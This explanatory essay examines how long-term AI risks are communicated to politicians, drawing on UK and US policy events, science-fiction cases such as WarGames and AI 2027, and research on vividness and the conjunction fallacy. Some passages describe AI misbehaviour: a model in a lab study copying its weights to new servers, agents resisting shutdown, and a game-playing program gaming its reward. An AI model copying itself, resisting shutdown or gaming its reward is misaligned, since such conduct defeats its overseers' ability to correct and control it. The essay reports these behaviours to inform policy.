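# Communicating long-term AI risks to politicians: concreteness, science fiction and national risk registers

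## What are long-term AI risks, and which politicians can act on them?

Long-term AI risks are possible harms from AI systems more capable than today's. The most serious is that people permanently lose control of such a system. The term usually also covers deliberate misuse of AI on a scale that no country has yet experienced. Researchers, company heads and at least one security chief have warned politicians about these risks, most visibly since 2023. Politicians find them difficult to handle because there is no past disaster to point to and experts disagree.

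### The basic terms

A *hypothetical risk* is a possible harm that has not yet occurred, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past frequency. Flood planners have long records of river levels, but there are no such records for novices building biological weapons with a chatbot's help. Even so, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out this possibility after testing, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies.

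*Misuse* means a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and it is the least hypothetical danger discussed here. In late November 2026 a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The investigation is still open, and the government infers AI's role from the attack's speed and nature. Within days the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was advising people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

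*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is very difficult or impossible. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks on a computer with little supervision) might copy itself onto servers its owners cannot reach and keep working after they try to shut it down. Researchers saw a crude version of the copying step in one laboratory study, where a model copied what they had told it were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against its operators' wishes, and has been deployed where it has the access to do damage.

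People can also lose control of AI without any system resisting them. Researchers at the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper chamber, call this passive loss of control. People stop checking AI decisions because the decisions come too fast, are too opaque, or have been right often enough that checking feels pointless. Competition between firms also encourages people to stop checking.

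*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. A single system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers, generals and salespeople would qualify, but a program that only beats every chess player would not.

*Extinction risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans, for instance because a system that nobody can control gains command of weapons and uses them. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find this plausible, while others do not, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Someone can be alarmed by the misuse of AI without being worried about extinction, so a politician who hears only "AI risk" does not know what the speaker is asking them to believe.

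### Why "long-term", and why people dispute it

People called these risks long-term because the systems that could cause the worst of them did not exist. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised "potential future risks" from autonomous AI but said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Before a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library told peers that experts agreed current systems could not undermine human control.

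A month later, Bengio and colleagues explained why. AI agents could reliably finish some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, but on longer ones they lost track of their progress. Loss of control would require agents to operate independently for sustained periods, which was therefore "not yet feasible".

That assessment soon became outdated. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", but day-long tasks are a different kind of work from half-hour ones.

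AI systems also now do much of the research that produces the next AI systems. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. By August its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

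At OpenAI, each researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. That last figure comes from *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post by ai-monitor that summarizes a letter government scientists sent to Burnham.

The end point of this trend is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build better successors without human involvement. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The scientists who wrote to Burnham said the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

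Whether all this makes "long-term" the wrong word depends on which of the three conditions for loss of control one considers. Longer tasks and AI-led research are evidence about systems' abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether systems would use those abilities against their operators or what access people will give them. The companies also chose the measures themselves, and a model that "leads" research under supervision is some way from one that needs no supervisor.

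People also disagree more deeply about what sort of technology AI is. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim sort opinion into three camps. The first regards AI as overhyped and expects its present limits to persist. The second expects superintelligence and wants drastic rules soon. The third regards AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that firms, armies and bureaucracies will absorb over decades, which leaves time to build defences. The third camp can still describe AI's risks as "long-term", but the second would consider that description dangerously out of date.

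The briefing suggests that policymakers ask anyone proposing a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect that evidence to arrive in time to act. The second question is a version of what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

The label "long-term" works better as a name for a group of dangers than as an estimate of when they will arrive. A minister who faces an election within a few years can also easily take it to mean "somebody else's problem".

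### Who can do what

Ministers control money and most of the legislative timetable. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives examples from Burnham's government. The Budget put a further £500 million into cyber defences, testing the most advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

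He had less power over the AI developers. He asked them to be transparent and offered them the state's help with testing. The UK has no AI-specific law that would have let him require transparency, and a promised AI bill has been delayed repeatedly.

Officials write the assessments and plans that ministers work from. Britain's central body on AI is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science department that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its directors warned Burnham that, if current trends continue, AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to supervise and restrain it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the warning out to MPs. Officials can warn a prime minister and draw up a plan, but they cannot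 vote the money for it or change the law.

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks to the country, each usually scored for likelihood and impact. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a fuller internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

Backbench members, who sit in a legislature but hold no government post, can ask questions, propose amendments and sit on committees that run inquiries. A question can expose a gap in policy without filling it. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND, which the government had commissioned to study loss-of-control emergencies, recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear definition of the term. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the science department, in a written question, how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition.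 The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he described the research that the government was funding, but he did not give a definition. The member could not compel him to give one, but the omission is now on the public record, where a committee or a journalist can follow it up.

Members also repeat warnings from officials. In a January 2026 House of Lords exchange, published by Westminster Brief, a peer pressed a minister on superintelligent AI by quoting the head of MI5 and the AI Security Institute. Ministers find it harder to dismiss the government's own experts than a campaigner.

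Another advantage of committees is that their hearings are scheduled in advance. Burnham made his November announcements at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and he had the institute publish its letter the same afternoon. Local legislators can hold hearings too. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that the companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). American members of Congress can go further than most British backbenchers by introducing major bills of their own, though few become law.

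Staff can't vote, but they strongly influence who gets a hearing. A member's aides sort the meeting requests and often draft the questions. Parliamentary researchers have a similar influence, though less directly. The House of Lords Library briefing for the January 2026 debate takes about 15 minutes to read and sets out proposals from four outside organisations, so any group it left out had to reach peers some other way. One of the four is ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence and has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians.

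### From Bletchley to Manchester, 2023 to 2026

Britain's involvement began in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present signed a declaration that named both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of substantial risk. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report* and to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes it as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

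Governments reaffirmed their safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but international attention then shifted away from safety. The Paris summit in February 2025 dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability, and Britain did not sign its final statement.

Long-term AI risks became a prominent political issue again in September 2026. Coxon published his criticisms of the companies early that month, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Jones as writing that the debate ranged from warnings of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before companies sold shares to the public, but that "either way,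 governments must now step in".

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed the bill. The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments from the companies, which it called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

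Burnham's proposal of 30 November 2026 is milder than the Sanders-Casar bill. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. The technology must serve the public good and be kept from people who would abuse it.

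The compact would not ban anything outright, and so far it is one government's proposal. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. The Straits Times reported that he also told MPs the picture was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. McCallum had hedged similarly a year earlier.

Both men evidently expected that stating the danger plainly might damage their credibility. How can anyone describe an unprecedented risk so that politicians neither laugh at it nor believe more than the evidence supports? What changes when officials list a danger in a national risk register? And why do governments so often do nothing about risks they have identified?

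## Does an AI warning that sounds like science fiction fail?

Some AI warnings that sound like science fiction fail, and others have influenced presidents. People often fail to distinguish between a listener dismissing a warning because it resembles a film and a speaker deliberately telling a story to make an unfamiliar danger easy to picture.

In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in the online magazine Spiked, Orlowski (2023) wrote that the White House and Whitehall were gripped by fear of a technology "that doesn't exist and may never exist".

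Senator Richard Blumenthal had noticed the same resemblance five months earlier and drawn the opposite conclusion. At a July 2023 hearing on AI rules, he said that "the science-fiction image" of an out-of-control device copying itself and perhaps creating diseases riveted the public. He told his three expert witnesses that their testimony reinforced these nightmares, then called for a regulatory agency and research into countermeasures.

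### What a resemblance to a film proves

A risk's resemblance to a film plot is not evidence for or against it. Screenwriters choose plots that will hold an audience, but whether a real AI system escapes its operators depends on what it can do, how it behaves and what people connect it to. Films have depicted both pandemics and alien invasions without changing the likelihood of either.

A warning's resemblance to science fiction affects listeners, and some features, most obviously robots, bring films to mind more than others. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence after four workshops with more than 150 experts, explains that fictional AI usually has a body because films need actors and stories need conflict. British news outlets then use pictures of the Terminator when they cover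 AI safety. Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, so this habit is partly local.

Before ChatGPT was released, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots*. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, and 36 gave only a short expression of anxiety such as "creepy". Most respondents did not reject the idea that computers might become more powerful than people. Some 44% had heard it before, 30% thought it likely to come true, and only 16% thought it unlikely. Just 14 respondents mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to show whether films had shaped people's views.

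The warnings that politicians now receive have little to do with robots. An AI system would need a network connection but no robot body to copy itself to new servers and keep working.

### Why a system need not be conscious or evil

Mentioning malice or consciousness also leads people to call a warning science fiction. An AI system can act against its developers' intentions without being conscious or evil, but films have led many people to assume that it would have to be one or the other.

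Developers train a system by rewarding a measurable result, which is often not quite the one they want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players while crashing into other boats and catching fire. The program did not need to be malicious to behave this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Blumenthal's witnesses, described this as the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

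Similarly, a system will usually not complete its task if someone shuts it down, so training that rewards completion can also reward preventing shutdown. The system can learn to do this without fearing death. Whether it is conscious is a separate question, since a chess program will take its opponent's queen whether or not it experiences anything.

The objection that software has no feelings does not rebut the warning that an advanced system might resist its operators. This does not show that one will, because that depends on how developers train it and what tests find.

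People who warn about AI have added to the confusion. The investor Ian Hogarth called superintelligence "God-like AI" in a widely shared *Financial Times* article in April 2023. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) lists other images, including H. P. Lovecraft's rebellious monsters and a machine that turns all the Earth's resources into paper clips. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, says such language may make speculative minds "intuitively vivid", but nobody has yet established how much it contributes.

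A warning most deserves to be called science fiction when it doesn't explain how the harm would come about. If a speaker goes from chatbots to human extinction in one sentence, listeners must fill in the missing steps themselves, and most have only films to draw on. A politician can reasonably ask which abilities the system would need, who would give it access, and why nobody would notice in time.

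Warning politicians is harder because experts do not agree on a single path to catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) One respondent said it was the belief that catastrophe is impossible. Another said it was expecting catastrophe to come from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that build up slowly. A third objected that current methods do not lead to general AI.

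### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings make two complaints. They say that the warnings are speculative, and that they distract from harms AI already causes.

Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, criticised speculation about AI at a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". She compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists had entertained the possibility and the press had covered it eagerly, but it did not happen. She argued that halting the research would have been a mistake.

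The comparison has a weakness, because AI researchers have no equivalent to the physicists' record of harmless collisions. Cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years.

Omaar objected to apocalyptic religious language, which she thought prevented good-faith work on the scenarios themselves. Many people who worry about extinction could agree with that. She did not ask senators to ignore the risk or argue that it distracts from present harms. She accepted that policymakers cannot tell which experts are right, and she proposed an institute to detect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and plan the response, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life.

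The distraction complaint took its most political form in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). The article reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the network would push AI apocalypse up the agenda, "potentially boxing out other worries", and so benefit the leading AI companies.

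A later article, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that staff with the same backing worked in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told the reporter that this money was skewing the discussion. The reporting is good evidence of who paid for the staff and where they worked. It is weaker evidence that concern about extinction distracted politicians from other AI problems, because it would need to identify a bill or hearing on a subject such as biased algorithms that was displaced by one on extinction.

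*Nature*'s editors told readers in June 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges both causal steps in one version of the complaint, which holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment, and that hype distracts from present harms. ChatGPT's release could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did cause the hype, someone would still have to show that hype reduces work on present harms. The paper is more sympathetic to the concern about technology executives, since those who resist regulation while promoting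 self-regulation certainly could draw attention away from present harms. Whether extinction talk gave those executives their influence is a separate question.

### Testing the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

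The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

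The existential headlines modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. Instead, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The rise in the third was smaller and could have been chance.

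One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would look true by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. After correction, the drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

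Overall, this is decent evidence against a large distraction effect on the public, but it does not exclude a small one. There is also no reason to suspect that the researchers were looking for a result friendly to extinction warnings, since Hoes announced the paper by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post by someone who takes extinction risk seriously, welcomed the finding but called that phrase "totally inappropriate".

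The experiments tell us little about politicians. The participants were members of the public on a survey panel, and reading a handful of headlines is very different from being lobbied for years or having a staff member with a particular interest. More importantly, participants rated each danger separately, so they could give every one nine out of ten, while a minister with room for one AI bill has to leave things out. The critics' complaint about Washington concerns staff, money and hearing time, which the experiments did not measure. The campaign group ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers are more direct evidence of how politicians react.

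The institutional version is hard to settle. Burnham's Budget funded both the protection of hospitals and tests of the most advanced AI. Either concern about each helped to get the other funded, or the tests took money that could have gone to hospitals.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable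 risk. He accuses *Nature*'s editors of dismissing the risk from AI without anything like the certainty this limit would demand.

One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. Worried experts do give such figures, but these are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and other experts reject them. Price's rule is a good reason to hear out a strange warning, but it is much less helpful for deciding how to divide a budget.

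### When belief does not lead to action

A warning can also fail when people accept it but do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages had not produced sustained public mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see where they fit into the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Most of them work for campaign or policy groups, so they know the practical problem well but have a stake in the answer.

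Ten months later, in September 2026, extinction warnings reached a far larger audience when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The post didn't describe robots or tell a story. People were alarmed because an insider had put a number on the danger and said his company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios compared it to hearing Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster before take-off.

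The hostile response had also changed, with many critics now treating Hubinger's statement as a communications blunder or as fear marketing. A speaker who avoids sounding like science fiction may still seem to be selling something. Trippenbach and colleagues could also still be right about sustained mobilization, since 110 million views do not demonstrate it.

### When fiction has moved leaders

The best-known case of fiction influencing security policy began on 4 June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into the US air defence command and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later he described the plot to senior officials and members of Congress, some of whom suppressed smiles. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse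 than you think".

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *Dark Territory*, writes that the question set off the studies and meetings that led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed in September 1984. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

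The government's own papers complicate this account. An early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting government telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The note does not mention the film, but it does point out that adding computers to the draft significantly changed its scope.

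The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), replaced the 1977 directive but continued programmes begun under it. The published parts cite advances in microelectronics and do not mention *WarGames*. This omission is only weak evidence against the film's influence, since few officials would credit a teen film in a presidential directive. The film may well explain why officials added computers to the policy, or why they rewrote it that summer, but they were building on an existing policy.

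Kaplan describes a warning that reached a president through fiction, though the effect did not last. The engineer Willis Ware warned about networked computers in a technical paper in 1967. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* later asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that officers at the air defence command left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. The film therefore carried Ware's warning to a president who was unlikely to read the paper. But members of Congress objected to the power that the directive NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency, and the issue disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

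Bill Clinton's case is similar. In 1998 the *New York Times* reported that Clinton had been alarmed by *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and had asked intelligence officials how credible it was. That May he announced plans to stockpile vaccines and medicines. But a Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Clinton had signed a counterterrorism directive covering such weapons that June, two years before the novel came out. The novel therefore cannot have started the policy, though it could have increased his interest or sped up a decision.

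The most recent example, *AI 2027*, is about AI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It is written almost as a diary and describes AI systems taking over AI research while the United States and China race each other. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

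We know from that interview that the scenario reached him, but not that it changed his mind. A reader who already feared losing to China could find plenty in the story to confirm the fear. Readers can also mistake a scenario for a firm prediction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, treats *AI 2027* as a claim that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but the scenario has two endings, and in one of them people keep control. The mistake is understandable, because added detail can make a story feel more likely while making the whole sequence less likely.

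These cases are also remembered because they succeeded. People tell the *WarGames* story because Reagan asked a good question afterwards, but nobody keeps a list of the films that presidents watched and forgot. *The Terminator* opened about five weeks after Reagan signed NSDD-145, and nobody credits it with prompting a directive on intelligent machines. Without a record of the failures, three successes cannot show that fiction usually works, or that it works better than an ordinary memo.

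They also cannot show that fiction moves leaders in the right direction. Three months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan had called for weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles. Critics called the plan "Star Wars", but the United States still spent billions of dollars on it and never built the shield he had described.

The Pentagon could check the plot of *WarGames* against computers that existed. Vessey took Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who knew how people broke into communications systems. The later chapters of *AI 2027* describe systems that nobody has built, so an official who gets the same question from a president today has much less to check them against.

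## How can an AI risk be made concrete without claiming more than is known?

Nobody can yet check a warning about future AI against the systems it describes, so the speaker needs to separate what people have already seen AI systems do from what might follow. This is easier if the warning is concrete, meaning that it specifies the system, how it could cause harm, who could be harmed, when this could happen, and what decision the listener has to make.

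"AI could escape human control" gives the listener almost none of this. A concrete version might be: "Within two years, AI agents that companies leave working overnight with open internet access could break into other firms' systems to finish a task, and ministers must decide whether companies should have to monitor them." This could easily be wrong, but it is useful partly because it is specific enough to check. An official can ask a few companies whether they leave agents running overnight and what those agents can reach, whereas it is much harder to know whom to ask about the first version.

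A description can be concrete without being vivid, as the sentence about overnight agents is. A picture of a burning city is vivid, but it doesn't show how the harm would happen or what decision is needed.

### Do near or vivid dangers weigh more?

Advice on communicating risk often assumes that people take a danger more seriously when it feels close. Some of the support for this comes from construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, that happen to people unlike them, or that seem unlikely. For example, people think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Loss of control over AI is distant in at least two ways, because it has not happened and might never happen. If the theory is right, listeners will think about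 it in general terms and neglect the practical steps.

A 2015 meta-analysis found that psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in 11,775 people across 27 countries and regions, using a questionnaire that asks people to choose between two descriptions of an action. For example, locking a door can be described as "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, as "securing the house".

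The original experiment on distance in time, published in 1998, found a large effect of 0.92 standard deviations. The replication found 0.08. For distance in space, the effect fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Likelihood is the kind of distance that matters most for hypothetical risks, and its effect was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options.

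A commentary defending the theory, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that many of the replication's participants were inattentive or were not reading in their native language, and that some of its manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also presents a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which find an effect of distance in time. The theory may therefore hold in some form, but it is weak support for confident advice about how to brief a minister.

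The replication also measured only how abstractly people think, not whether they give near events more weight when making decisions. Calderon and colleagues note that earlier attempts to replicate such knock-on effects on judgment and behaviour had mixed or null results.

By 1984, experiments had found that making a message vivid could make it more persuasive, make it less persuasive, or have no effect. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed that the result depends on whether what comes to the listener's mind is favourable to the message, and their own experiments supported this. If they are right, a vivid account of a runaway AI could backfire with a listener who immediately thinks of the Terminator.

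The better argument for concreteness is that listeners can check a concrete claim and see what the speaker wants them to do, whether or not the claim feels close or frightening.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

Concrete detail also has a drawback, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in a 1983 paper. In July 1982 they had questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others how likely it was that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen.

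The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The forecasters therefore rated the invasion and the break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone. This cannot be right, because any future that contains both events also contains the break. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

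Other questions produced the same pattern. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the average estimate of the chance of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

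Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are together. A break in relations looks fairly likely if Soviet troops have just entered Poland. That higher figure raises people's estimate for both events together, even though an invasion was unlikely.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The second group's version reminded them of a route to a break that the first group may have overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low, because it should have covered every route. Similarly, a listener who considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely may not have thought of many ways it could happen.

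The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised another objection, arguing that many such errors disappear when people work with frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. Frequencies are also hard to apply to AI catastrophe. A researcher can ask how many of 100 men have had a heart attack, but there are no past encounters with superintelligence to count.

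Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and help set bounds on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. A month-by-month story such as *AI 2027* can therefore give a politician good questions to ask, but its detail is no reason to believe it.

The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends noticing every "and" in a forecast and lowering the probability for each one, by at least a factor of four in the Polish case. The right reduction depends on the detail. Adding "and its operators are surprised" to "the system escapes" barely lowers the probability, but adding "and copies itself to a data centre in Norway" lowers it a lot.

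### The arithmetic, with invented probabilities

An example shows how details and alternative routes affect a probability. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose the danger is that an AI system copies itself to outside servers within ten years and its operators cannot get it back. This requires three things:

- Some system has the ability to do it. Call the chance 0.5.
- A system with that ability also tends to use it against its operators' wishes. Call the chance 0.4.
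- A system with both the ability and the tendency has the access it needs, and nobody stops it in time. Call the chance 0.2.

These steps roughly follow the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out. The second and third numbers are conditional, meaning that each assumes the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of all three is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04,$$

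or 4%.

Now suppose the speaker adds that an escaped system would have a 50% chance of hiding on a power company's servers. The story is more gripping, but its probability is now 2% instead of 4%. The chance of an escape is still 4%, because the system could also hide somewhere else. A sceptic who rejects the power company story has therefore addressed only half of the risk, and a campaigner who presents that story as the forecast has a 50% chance of being wrong about the details even if an escape happens.

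There may also be other ways to lose control. If there were three independent routes, each with a 4% chance, the chance that at least one occurs would be about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios can make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who hears one detailed story may therefore overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the total chance of losing control.

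The 11.5% figure depends on the routes being independent, and real ones probably would not be. All three might need the same breakthrough in AI's abilities, or the same monitoring system might block them all. The total would be 4% if the routes always occurred together and 12% if no two could occur together.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting guesses. Changing the probabilities of the three steps to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.6%, while 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 give 16.8%. Someone could defend either set, so quoting "4%" alone would imply knowledge that nobody has. Telling a politician which step experts disagree about most is usually more helpful. If they disagree about access, for example, the government can act on access without settling whether advanced systems will want to escape.

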